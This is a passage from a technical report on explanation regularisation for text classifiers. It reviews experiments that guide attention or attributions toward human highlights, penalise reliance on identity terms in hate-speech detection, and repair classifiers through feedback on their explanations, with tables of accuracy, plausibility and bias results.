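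For natural language inference, adding noise to the highlighted words lowered accuracy, as predicted, but no amount of noise in the other words raised it. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced all the highlighted words in the training pairs, BERT's accuracy on MNLI matched fell from 75.6% to 53.3%. Replacing all the other words lowered it to 70.8%. The two kinds of noise are hard to compare because the experiment used only pairs with at least ten highlighted tokens, so many pairs had more highlighted words than other words.

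The experiment also doesn't directly test training with highlights as feedback. Random replacement removes any information the words carried, while a penalty on attributions leaves the whole text in place, so the model may still use all of it.

### Do highlighted words keep their label elsewhere?

Katakkar and colleagues looked for evidence of transfer by measuring what share of the highlighted words keep their usual label in outside data. The share is 48% on Amazon, 51% on the rewritten reviews, 60% on the tweets, 65% on Yelp and 67% on the film snippets. For pairs of adjacent words, it ranges from 50% to 65%. They call these percentages relatively large.

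With two labels, however, a word that carries no sentiment has about a 50% chance of keeping its majority label. If some words always keep their label and the rest keep it half the time, 65% agreement would mean that 30% of the words are reliable, and 48% or 51% agreement would mean that almost none are. Katakkar and colleagues do not give the same percentages for unhighlighted words, which would show whether highlighting picks out stable words.

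### Guiding attention changes little except the attention

Studies of explanation regularisation had typically checked its effect using the guided attribution, the same scores that the penalty pushes towards the highlights. Those scores should agree better with the highlights after training, but this does not necessarily mean that the model makes its decisions differently. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared the guided attribution with attributions that were not used in training.

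They trained BigBird on film snippets from SST, penalised the absolute error between attributions and marks, and repeated each version with fifteen seeds. One version guided attention in the top layer, another guided attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and a third guided input-times-gradient. They used two further methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for analysis because both take too long to compute during training. ALTI combines attention weights with the vectors they act on and follows the result through all the layers. DecompX splits each token's vector into contributions from the input words and carries this split through the whole network, with or without the label head. In the researchers' tests, ALTI and DecompX best identified the words that affect the model's output.

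They measured plausibility with AUC, the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen highlighted word gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unhighlighted word. A score of 50 means the attributions are unrelated to the highlighting, and a lower score means unhighlighted words tend to get higher attributions.

| Plausibility on SST, by guided attribution | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with label head | DecompX without |
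|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Input-times-gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Guiding attention raised attention's plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6, but the other scores gave little sign that the model had learned to use the highlighted words. Both DecompX scores stayed within half a point of the baseline, and rollout and input-times-gradient did not move either. ALTI rose by 5.5 points, more than its variation between seeds can easily explain, but part of that rise probably comes from the top layer's attention weights, which enter ALTI's calculation directly.

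The pattern was similar on 50 Yelp reviews that the researchers annotated with the help of a language model. The plausibility score rose from 51.9 to 69.7 for attention, while it went from 66.2 to 67.4 for ALTI and from 59.5 to 59.1 for DecompX with the label head. The researchers also compared how guided and unguided models ranked the words of each text. By every method except attention, the two rankings agreed about as closely as the rankings of two unguided models with different seeds.

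### How a model can satisfy the penalty in its top layer

By the top layer, the vector at a word's position can also hold information from other words. In the earlier example "Spielberg film is superb", a lower layer can copy information about "Spielberg" into the position of "superb". If the top layer gives that position all its attention, the penalty is zero, but the predicted label may still depend on "Spielberg".

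Rollout would detect this route. It averages each layer's attention weights with a direct link from each position to itself, because a transformer layer also passes on the old vector, and then multiplies the results through the layers. Suppose that in a two-layer network, the position of "superb" gives 80% of its lower-layer attention to "Spielberg" and 20% to itself, while the other positions attend only to themselves. Averaging in the direct link changes these shares to 40% for "Spielberg" and 60% for "superb". If the top layer attends only to "superb", top-layer attention gives that word 100%, whereas rollout divides influence between "Spielberg" and "superb" in a 40:60 ratio.

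This account fits the measurements of Ferreira and colleagues, who computed plausibility layer by layer and found that guiding attention had raised it only at the top. Training finds weights that reduce both losses. If changing the last layer reduces the explanation loss without raising the label loss much, there is little need to change the layers below it.

Guiding a different layer would not necessarily help. For example, Eilertsen and colleagues guided an attention head in BERT's eighth layer, but the seven layers below it can already mix information from different words.

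This kind of evasion is harder when the penalty uses rollout or input-times-gradient, because both depend on the whole network. Yet in the table, guiding either one barely affected even its own plausibility. Training had mostly failed to reduce the penalty. For rollout, the explanation loss ended at 0.064, though training on that loss alone reduced it to 0.032. For attention, the figures were 0.040 and 0.030. The researchers chose settings by how well the models predicted labels, which favours models that give up agreement with the highlights when the two goals conflict.

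### What happens when the model has to comply

To find out what real compliance would do, Ferreira and colleagues turned the penalty into a constraint:

minimise the label loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

To set the bound b, they first trained on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go, then chose a value close to that minimum. They trained under this constraint in the usual way, by letting the penalty's weight grow while the explanation loss was above the bound and shrink once it was below.

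Even the constraint had little effect on other attributions when it was applied to attention. Attention's plausibility reached 87.6, but both DecompX scores fell slightly below the baseline. Constraining rollout did change the model. ALTI's plausibility rose from 59.0 to 87.9, and DecompX's rose from 58.5 to 76.9 with the label head and from 57.5 to 81.3 without it. Constraining input-times-gradient had a smaller effect, raising ALTI's plausibility to 74.8 and DecompX's to 61.3 with the label head and 64.8 without it.

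The next table shows that the constrained rollout models did worse out of domain. If relying on the highlighted words improved accuracy there, these models should have done especially well.

| F1 score, mean of 15 seeds | SST (in-domain) | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon films and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
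| Penalty on attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Penalty on rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Penalty on input-times-gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
| Constraint on attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constraint on rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
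| Constraint on input-times-gradient | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

The largest drop, from 91.0 to 75.8 on the long film reviews, came from constraining input-times-gradient. This result is also the least trustworthy, because training was unstable and only about one seed in three reduced both losses. The researchers trained extra models to get fifteen that did, and even these varied enormously.

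Rollout gives better evidence. Its models trained reliably, came to rely on the highlighted words by every measure, and lost 3.3 points on SST and between 1.5 and 2.5 points on the other datasets. In the toy calculation at the start of the report, shifting reliance from a spurious cue to the evidence lowered accuracy on the training distribution and raised it elsewhere, but these models lost accuracy on both.

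This does not show that relying on evidence is bad for a classifier, because the constraint requires more than that. Highlights cover almost half the words in an average SST snippet, and the target gives each an equal share of the attribution, whether the word is "superb" or a minor part of the same phrase. A model may do better by relying heavily on two of the highlighted words and using a little of the remaining text.

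A moderate increase in reliance might therefore still help. Ferreira and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 100 and found that as the explanation loss fell, the label loss rose, more steeply for rollout than for attention. But they measured this trade-off on SST's development set, where giving up a spurious cue would also raise the label loss. Out-of-domain scores for rollout at intermediate weights would be a fairer test of whether moderate reliance helps.

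The researchers also compared individual models. Neither in-domain plausibility nor in-domain F1 predicted how well a model did on outside data, and even plausibility measured on the outside reviews did not predict F1 on those reviews. A developer therefore can't identify the model that will transfer best by choosing the one with the most plausible attributions.

### Fewer bad runs

The most consistent effect of the ordinary attention penalty was to reduce variation between seeds. The standard deviation fell by between a third and just over a half on all four out-of-domain datasets. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that one merit of explanation regularisation may be that training less often produces a model that does poorly out of domain.

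On the long film reviews, such failures could account for nearly all of the average gain of 2.1 points. If three of fifteen baseline runs scored ten points below the others, they would lower the mean by two points and produce a standard deviation of about 4.1, close to the actual 4.4. Joshi and colleagues used three seeds, too few to confirm this explanation.

The higher averages are themselves uncertain. Two-sided Welch tests on the reported numbers compare the ordinary penalties with the baseline on outside data. Only one of the twelve comparisons, the gain on Yelp with guided attention, is significant, and one significant result in twelve could be luck.

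If the model's reliance on the highlighted words hardly changes, the penalty may prevent the bad runs by acting as a general regularizer. It adds a second training objective, which could keep the model from fitting the training labels too closely.

The difference may also come from how the researchers trained the two kinds of model. They tuned each version separately, which gave a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the baseline and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for guided attention. A lower learning rate changes the pretrained weights more gradually, and this alone might prevent some failures. The explanation loss also partly determined when the guided models stopped training, as in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. A baseline with the same learning rate and number of training steps would separate these effects from the effect of the highlights.

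### Evidence that placement still matters

The strongest reason to doubt that models evade the penalty completely comes from natural language inference. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled their attention targets, BERT did worse than with no guidance. If a model could always satisfy a top-layer penalty without affecting its predictions, shuffled targets should have been harmless. Models may evade the penalty only partially, or evading it may harm performance more when the targets point to the wrong words.

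Their experiment used a different task and model and far more training data. Ferreira and colleagues tested one model on sentiment alone and argue that other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. The shuffling result is a reason to check, and an obvious way would be to measure non-guided attributions in Stacey and colleagues' models.

Joshi and colleagues found a gain in contrast consistency on film reviews. This is another kind of evidence, because measuring it doesn't require an attribution method. Relying more on the decisive words would produce such a gain, but a generally better model would also score higher, and the gain was barely significant.

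The 2025 experiments of Kamp and colleagues approach the question from the side of the highlights. For each text, they measured how much a model's confidence in the label changes when it receives only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = probability given the full text − probability given only the highlighted words

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the whole text and 0.7 on the highlighted words alone, the sufficiency score is 0.2. A score near zero means the highlighted words are enough, and a negative score means the rest of the text lowered the probability of the correct label. If guidance works by making a model use the highlighted words, it should help most on datasets where those words are most informative. But Kamp and colleagues found that good sufficiency scores did not predict which datasets or models would benefit.

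They suggest that the score mainly reflects the effect of the text that was left out. Deleting that text can also leave input unlike anything in the training data, and a model may respond to it erratically. Their finding is therefore a weak objection to the usual explanation, but it does count against the simple remedy of discarding uninformative highlights before training. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) examines such a filter for reports that state where a cancer began. The study treats its experts' highlights as plausible by default but notes that they may not be faithful, and it uses sufficiency to sort better highlights from worse ones.

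### Perturbing the irrelevant parts instead

Ferreira and colleagues suggest improving the penalty by learning which layers and attention heads to guide, or by learning which highlights to use. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, go further. They drop the attribution method and train a model to give the right answer even when the irrelevant parts of an example change.

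They argue that even a penalty covering every layer would have a weakness, because an input gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to one training example. If a function is shaped like a staircase, with a training example in the middle of each step, its gradient is zero at every example. A gradient penalty would therefore be zero, even though the height changes greatly from one end to the other. In the same way, a model can be insensitive to small changes in an irrelevant feature but give a different answer after a large one.

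Heo and colleagues showed this with a small network and two-dimensional data in which only the horizontal position should matter. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point but curved in between. Strong smoothing, which limits how quickly the model's output can change anywhere, straightened it. They also proved, for a simpler kind of model, that a gradient penalty makes the model robust to large changes only if such smoothing is strong. But smoothing weakens the relevant features too.

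Their alternative adds a second label loss, computed on a perturbed copy of each example:

loss = label loss on x + α × the largest label loss on any x + ε·m

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the others, so the perturbation ε changes only the irrelevant ones. The setting κ limits the size of ε, and α weights the second term. Trying every perturbation during training is impossible, so one version uses random noise, and a stronger one follows the gradient of the loss for several steps to find a harmful perturbation.

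The researchers tested these methods on three sets of images with known spurious features. In the first, each handwritten digit appeared beside a coloured decoy that predicted the label during training but was misleading in the test. In the second, a classifier had to recognise diseased leaves without using the background. In the third, coloured patches appeared beside half of the harmless skin lesions and none of the cancerous ones. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst group of images, averaged over three seeds.

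| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random perturbations | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case perturbations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case perturbations and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Worst-case perturbations beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets, and combining the two greatly improved the result on the digits. The researchers attribute this to each method's effect on the gradients. The penalty made the gradients on the decoy very small but also shrank those on the digit. A related perturbation method, which computes guaranteed bounds on the model's output, kept the digit's gradients large but left some sensitivity to the decoy.

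Perturbation alone works poorly when there are many irrelevant features, because no search can cover all the ways of changing them. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model trained under random perturbations. The model has one relevant feature, which measures the target with noise of variance 1/K, and D irrelevant features that match the target exactly in training. The relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, that weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 with 90.

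Text is a hard case because in a 600-word review with 60 highlighted words, the mask would cover the other 540, many of which may be harmless or useful. Heo and colleagues tested only images, where adding a little noise to a pixel makes sense. Words do not vary continuously, so a text version would have to replace them or perturb the vectors that represent them.

Kaushik and colleagues came closest to such a version when they randomly replaced unhighlighted words. Replacing half of those words improved Longformer's accuracy on Amazon, the tweets and Yelp, but replacing all of them lowered it below the starting level. Heo and colleagues' loss might lessen that trade-off, because it also trains the model on the original text.

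## What happens when people mark words the model should ignore?

Classifiers trained to ignore marked words usually raise fewer false alarms on harmless texts that contain them. Most of the evidence comes from hate-speech detection, where developers list the names of social groups and penalise a model for relying on them. The benefit is clearest on news articles, which mention these groups without abusing them. There is no good evidence that the penalty helps a classifier find hate speech on an unfamiliar forum, and in one experiment it made detection worse.

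### A list of identity terms

Names such as "Muslim" and "gay" occur in a large share of the abusive posts on which developers train, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as abuse. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe a classifier that gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. They retrained it with an added penalty:

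loss = label loss + λ Σ (a − t)²

Here a is a word's attribution and t is its target, which is zero for every identity term on the list. For all other words the target equals the attribution, so they add nothing to the penalty. A penalty on every unhighlighted word would instead cover most of the text. After retraining, the model gave both sentences a probability of about 14%.

The attributions came from integrated gradients. Plain gradients shrink when a model is confident, and this method gets around that by adding up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input to the real one. For example, if the output is a logistic function of one feature with a weight of 4, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.98 as the feature goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying the feature by its gradient at the end gives only 0.07, while integrated gradients gives 0.48, the whole rise. Using 50 steps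 along the line increased training time from one minute to 30.

Liu and Avci trained a small convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT, on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. They compared the penalty with a cruder remedy that replaces every identity term with the same placeholder.

| Mean of five runs | Labels only | Penalty on identity terms | Placeholder |
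|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all comments | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.607 |
| F1, comments with identity terms | 0.692 | 0.697 | 0.528 |
| False alarms, comments with identity terms | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Missed toxic comments, same set | 5.7% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

The percentages are shares of all comments in that set. The penalty removed about a quarter of the false alarms and barely changed the number of misses. The placeholder removed as many false alarms, but did so by missing far more abuse. These comments came from the same source as the training data, where the names still predict toxicity, so the test could not show the full effect.

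For a less biased test, Liu and Avci filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity terms. They added up how far each term's false-alarm rate differed from the overall rate. The sum fell from 2.77 to 0.01 with the penalty and to exactly zero with the placeholder. The placeholder guarantees a zero because it makes all versions of a template identical, so equal treatment on such a test doesn't show that a classifier judges the rest of the sentence well. The AUC, the chance that a random toxic sentence gets a higher score than a random harmless one, is more informative about that. It rose from 0.885 to 0.952 with the penalty and to 0.930 with the placeholder.

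### Ignoring a name without ignoring its context

Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier neglects identity terms even when someone uses them as insults. A related problem is abuse that depends on a combination of words. "Parasites" is harmless in a biology text, and a group's name is harmless in most news reports, but a post that calls the group parasites is hateful. If a linear classifier gives the name a weight of zero, "parasites" adds the same amount to the hate score of the post and the biology text, and the name adds nothing to either.

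Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to avoid this with a different attribution method. The simplest version, occlusion, masks a word and measures how much the hate score drops. Their preferred version, sampling and occlusion, also replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model and averages the drop over several replacements. The average estimates how much the word contributes regardless of the words around it.

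Suppose a classifier adds 3 to the hate score only when a group's name and "parasites" occur together. Masking the name in the hateful post lowers the score by 3, so a squared penalty on occlusion would be 9. Training would then discourage the classifier from using a sensible combination of words. Sampling the neighbouring words usually removes "parasites". If it remains in one of five samples, the average drop is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. A classifier that added 3 for the name alone would get a penalty of 9 with or without sampling.

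Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. To choose the words the model should ignore, they trained a linear classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words. They used ten of these for Stormfront.

### Fewer false alarms on news

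Their out-of-domain test used 12,500 New York Times texts containing the 25 names. They assumed that none of these were hate speech except in quotations, so every flagged text counted as a false alarm. For example, ordinary BERT flagged a sentence about ethnic hatred between black Africans. A classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on this test, so the score means little without the results on real hate speech from Gab. The table gives both, averaged over ten runs. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

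| BERT trained on Gab (%) | Precision, Gab | Recall, Gab | F1, Gab | False alarms, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 |
| Names deleted from all texts | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Occlusion penalty | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 10.6 |
| Sampling and occlusion, weak penalty | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| Sampling and occlusion, strong penalty | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

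The strong penalty more than halved the false alarms on news without lowering recall. Deleting the names worked equally well on news, but the classifier then missed more hate speech. If the plain occlusion penalty had destroyed useful combinations, it should have lowered recall. It lowered precision instead, so the advantage of sampling may have a different cause here than in the toy example.

The strong penalty reduced false alarms on news but increased them on Gab. Based on its precision and recall, it raised roughly 143 false alarms among the 1,214 harmless Gab test posts, compared with 107 for the labels-only model. The weak penalty left the number on Gab about the same and still reduced false alarms on news by a quarter.

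The strong penalty lowered the false-alarm rate on news from 7.7% to 4.6% for models trained on Stormfront, while F1 on Stormfront stayed about the same. The drop in false alarms is borderline significant in a two-sided Welch test on the published figures.

Fewer false alarms on news are a change in the model's decisions, so they are better evidence that what the model relies on has changed than closer agreement between attention and highlights would be. The penalty may also be harder to evade, because occlusion measures how the output changes when a word is removed. However, the news texts all contained names from the ignore-list, so the test can't show whether the classifier still overreacts to unlisted names, such as "immigrants" or "Asian".

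Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and only partly confirmed the results. For Gab, the weak penalty lowered false alarms on news from 29.5% to 25.4%, which could be chance. Plain occlusion lowered them to 9.8%, but precision on Gab fell from 64.9% to 49.8%. For Stormfront, the strong penalty did not reduce false alarms on news, which went from 8.1% to 9.1%, and recall on the forum fell from 57.7% to 51.8%. They also trained on a new set of tweets, on which the penalty raised the in-domain F1 score from 51.6 to 66.4. Nothing in the original experiments suggests such a large gain, so it needs confirmation.

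### No clear gain on another forum

News is a favourable test because the names in it carry almost no information about hate. Kennedy and colleagues also tested each model on the other forum, which is closer to the usual question about distribution shift.

| F1 score, mean of ten runs | Gab to Stormfront | Stormfront to Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 42.8 ± 1.2 | 53.8 ± 5.5 |
| Names deleted | 39.1 ± 1.3 | 55.3 ± 4.0 |
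| Occlusion penalty | 40.6 ± 1.6 | 56.9 ± 1.8 |
| Sampling and occlusion, weak penalty | 41.9 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| Sampling and occlusion, strong penalty | 39.2 ± 2.7 | 56.8 ± 3.9 |

Every remedy lowered the score of models trained on Gab, and all the losses except the one with the weak penalty are significant by a Welch test. Models trained on Stormfront scored higher on Gab with every remedy, but all these gains could be due to chance.

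A likely reason for the losses is that a group's name still predicts hate speech on a second hostile forum. In the toy calculation at the start of the report, ignoring the cue helped because its agreement with the label fell from 90% to 50%. If it had fallen only to 85%, a classifier that followed the cue would still have beaten one that followed the evidence. A developer moderating another extremist forum may therefore lose accuracy by making the classifier ignore the names. Someone moderating a general news site has much more to gain, and even on the forum, fairness may be a reason to accept the loss.

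### Rules about combinations of words

In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let annotators say when a word matters, instead of marking it as irrelevant everywhere. The researchers adapt a classifier trained on one source to another, for which they have texts but no labels. Annotators look at the classifier's attributions for a few of the new texts. When something seems wrong, they give the correct label, describe the pattern and say which attribution scores should go up or down.

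A description can name words, give their type or, unlike an ignore-list, state how they relate. For example, an annotator could specify that "jews" and "parasite" occur within three words of each other and ask for a stronger interaction between them. The penalty then applies to that interaction as well as to the attributions of single words.

Software translates each description into a logical rule and searches the unlabelled texts for matches. In the paper's main example, a sentiment classifier gives too little weight to "distressing" in "They prove more distressing than attractive". The annotator's rule matches a negative word followed immediately by "than" and a positive word, and specifies a higher attribution for the negative word. The software also accepts synonyms, so the rule applies to "more depressing than entertaining" as well.

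Distances can be approximate too. If a rule allows a distance of d₀ words and the actual distance d is larger, the match gets a score of

1 − ¼ ((d − d₀)/(d₀ + 1))²

or zero if that is negative. With a limit of three words and an actual distance of five, the score is about 0.94. If a rule has two conditions, the software adds their scores and subtracts 1, so 0.94 and 0.80 give 0.74. One explanation can thus affect many texts, but a mistaken one also spreads.

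Yao and colleagues report better performance on the new source in three pairs of datasets, covering hate speech and sentiment, and less bias towards group names. Their method has an advantage over an ignore-list, because annotators see texts from the new source and the method gives their labels to the matched texts. Comparing it with the unadapted classifier therefore can't separate the effect of the advice about words from that of the new labels.

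Both methods depend on people noticing which words mislead the model. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) describes a way to build the list automatically. After each pass through the training data, software extracts words that seem to reflect patterns specific to that data. During the next pass, it either masks those words or pushes their attributions towards zero. This can find misleading words that no one thought to list, but no person has judged whether they are irrelevant.

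### Marking the abusive words instead

The same penalty can also raise attributions. Liu and Avci set the target attribution to 1 for words on a list of toxic terms and trained on small samples of the Wikipedia comments. With 1% or 5% of the data, about 960 or 4,800 comments, accuracy was much higher than with labels alone. The advantage shrank with more data, as the ordinary classifier learned to rely on those words anyway. With the smallest samples, however, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either classifier. The gain is therefore mainly evidence that the list was informative, and a developer could have used the list without a neural network.

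More recent work uses highlights on individual posts. For example, Eilertsen and colleagues' method, Supervised Rational Attention, uses them to guide a single attention head in BERT. They trained on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 English posts, and compared the result with published models, including BERT-HateXplain, which also guided BERT's attention with human marks.

| HateXplain test posts | BERT, labels only | BERT-HateXplain | Supervised Rational Attention |
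|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| Overlap of attention with highlights | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.539 |
| Bias: both kinds of post name a group | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
| Bias: only the harmless posts name a group | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| Bias: only the toxic posts name a group | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.835 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels. The overlap score counts a match when more than half of all the words that are either highlighted or attended to by the model are both. The new method more than doubled the best earlier overlap score, 0.222 from a recurrent network, but classification hardly improved. All three bias measures are AUCs, so higher is better. A low score on the second is a sign of false alarms about groups, and on the third, of missed abuse. The new method did worse than BERT-HateXplain on two of the three.

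The lower bias scores cannot be attributed to the highlights. In Eilertsen and colleagues' own setup, the first bias measure was 0.717 with the penalty off and between 0.711 and 0.722 at every strength they tried. The gap to the published BERT models must come from another difference in training or testing. The highlights also cannot fully explain the good result on missed abuse, which Eilertsen and colleagues describe as only a slight improvement over their own baseline.

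The large gain in overlap was in the same attention head that the penalty guided, and earlier experiments on sentiment showed how little such a gain can mean. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the words with the most attention weakens a prediction. It was 0.417 with guided attention and 0.447 for BERT trained on labels alone, so there is no sign that the newly favoured words mattered more to the decision. The method did better on another check, because the words with high attention were enough by themselves to sustain the prediction.

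BERT-MRP, a model from 2022, is first trained to predict which words annotators marked, then to classify posts. A model can evidently classify well without closely matching human highlights, since BERT-MRP's overlap with them was only 0.141, but it had the best macro F1 in the comparison (0.699) and the best scores on all three bias measures.

A Portuguese experiment with 7,000 posts had similar results. Macro F1 rose from 0.903 to 0.910, and overlap rose from zero to 0.716. But SHAP, a method that computes attributions after training, reached an overlap of 0.740 on a different Portuguese model trained without highlights. In both languages, the test posts came from the same collection as the training posts, so the experiments didn't test whether highlighting abusive words helps on an unfamiliar platform.

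Individual examples can also mislead. The researchers present a hateful post that compares refugees with rabid foxes as a success, because attention moved to the words annotators had marked. The probability of the correct label rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still rated "offensive" more likely, at 60%. In another post, 99% of the attention fell on a reclaimed racial slur, and the model correctly labelled the post as normal. Attention can show that a word received weight, but not whether it counted for or against abuse.

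### When annotators disagree

Katakkar and colleagues left hate speech out of their experiments because people disagree so much about what it is. They cite earlier work that found low agreement among crowd workers and differences between crowd workers and experts. If the annotators of two datasets apply different standards, a classifier can learn the first dataset's standard perfectly and still be less accurate on the second. A change in accuracy may therefore reflect the difference in labeling rather than how well the classifier handles unfamiliar text.

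In Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT trained on Gab had an F1 score of 67.9 on Gab and 42.8 on Stormfront. About ten points of that drop would occur even if the classifier made errors at the same rates on both forums, because hate speech makes up 23% of the Gab test set and only 12% of the Stormfront one. The remaining 15 points could come from unfamiliar language or from different labelling. The two annotation guides were similar, but annotators judged whole posts from Gab and single sentences from Stormfront.

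Annotators disagree about highlights as well as labels, so developers have to choose how to combine the highlights. BERT-HateXplain averages them, so a word that one of three annotators highlighted gets a smaller weight than one that all three highlighted. Supervised Rational Attention instead keeps a word if at least half of the annotators marked it. A word needs two marks when there are three annotators but only one when there are two, so with two annotators the mask contains every word that either of them chose. Voting gives the model a clear target but doesn't preserve how much the annotators disagreed about each word.

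Eilertsen and colleagues also examined their model's predictions and found 335 test posts whose labels seemed inconsistent. Without those posts, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. The test set had about 2,015 posts, so the model had misclassified roughly 300 of the 335, and removing them would have raised accuracy even if their labels were correct. The researchers concede that some of these cases may be legitimate disagreements. Finding out how many would require new labels from people who had not seen the model's predictions.

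## Can people repair a classifier by correcting its explanations?

People can repair a classifier by correcting its explanations if its fault is easy to recognise. In two experiments, crowd workers corrected newsgroup classifiers that relied on the names of people who had posted there, which made the classifiers more accurate on web pages from other sources. Repairs of less obvious faults brought much smaller gains, and one attempt made the fault worse. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because neither experiment included people who gave the same feedback without seeing the explanations.

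### Explain, correct and update

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the process as a three-step loop in which software explains the model's behaviour, people respond to the explanation, and developers use the responses to update the model. Repeating the loop with new explanations lets people correct the worst faults first and smaller ones later. Wu and colleagues (2019) warned that corrections can improve individual predictions but together make the model worse, so developers need to test the whole model after each update.

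A local explanation covers a single prediction and might consist of the attributions for the words in one review. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by listing the words with the highest attributions across all reviews. Local explanations give more detail, but someone has to inspect many of them. A global explanation is quicker to read but may leave out a fault that affects only a few texts.

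If the explanation shows the model's actual weights, people can change those weights directly. In an experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020), feedback that a word supported one label raised the word's weight for that label by 20% and lowered it for the other label by 20%. With more complex models, developers edit the training texts and retrain, or change how the model is trained, for instance by adding a penalty on attributions.

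The survey covers 15 studies, the latest from 2021. Ten collected feedback from real people, four simulated it, and one did not report which. Only two studies used pretrained language models, while ten used older classifiers such as naive Bayes, which scores a label by how often each word occurs in training texts with that label.

### Deleting words from a newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contain headers and author names that predict the topic within the newsgroups but nowhere else. To test whether the classifier relied on these clues, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words from the posts themselves.

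| Accuracy (%) | Newsgroup posts | Religious web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Trained on posts cleaned by hand | 88.6 | 69.0 |

A developer who looked only at in-domain accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. But crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers for up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation, were good at telling which classifier would work better in the real world.

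The three-round repair experiment from the start of the report began with the original classifier and ten workers. Each worker saw ten predictions, each explained with ten words, and each worker's deletions produced a new classifier. The researchers showed each of these ten classifiers to five more workers, which produced 50 classifiers, and repeated the step to get 250. The workers judged only whether a word had anything to do with religion or atheism and did not know that the web pages existed, yet average accuracy on those pages rose after every round.

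Workers spent just under 11 minutes on three rounds and removed about 200 words on average. Since three rounds could display at most 300 words, they rejected at least two thirds of what they saw. They also agreed well, as 174 of the 200 words were each removed by at least half of the workers.

For these figures, software chose the ten posts so that their explanations covered as many influential words as possible. When the posts were chosen at random, workers removed 157 words and the classifiers improved less, so it matters which explanations people see. But the experiment can't show whether workers needed explanations, because all of them saw some. They might have struck out the same names from a plain list of frequent words in the posts.

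Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention a related criticism by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2020), who called such tests too easy. Simple preprocessing that removes names and punctuation could fix many of the same faults without feedback.

### Switching off learned features

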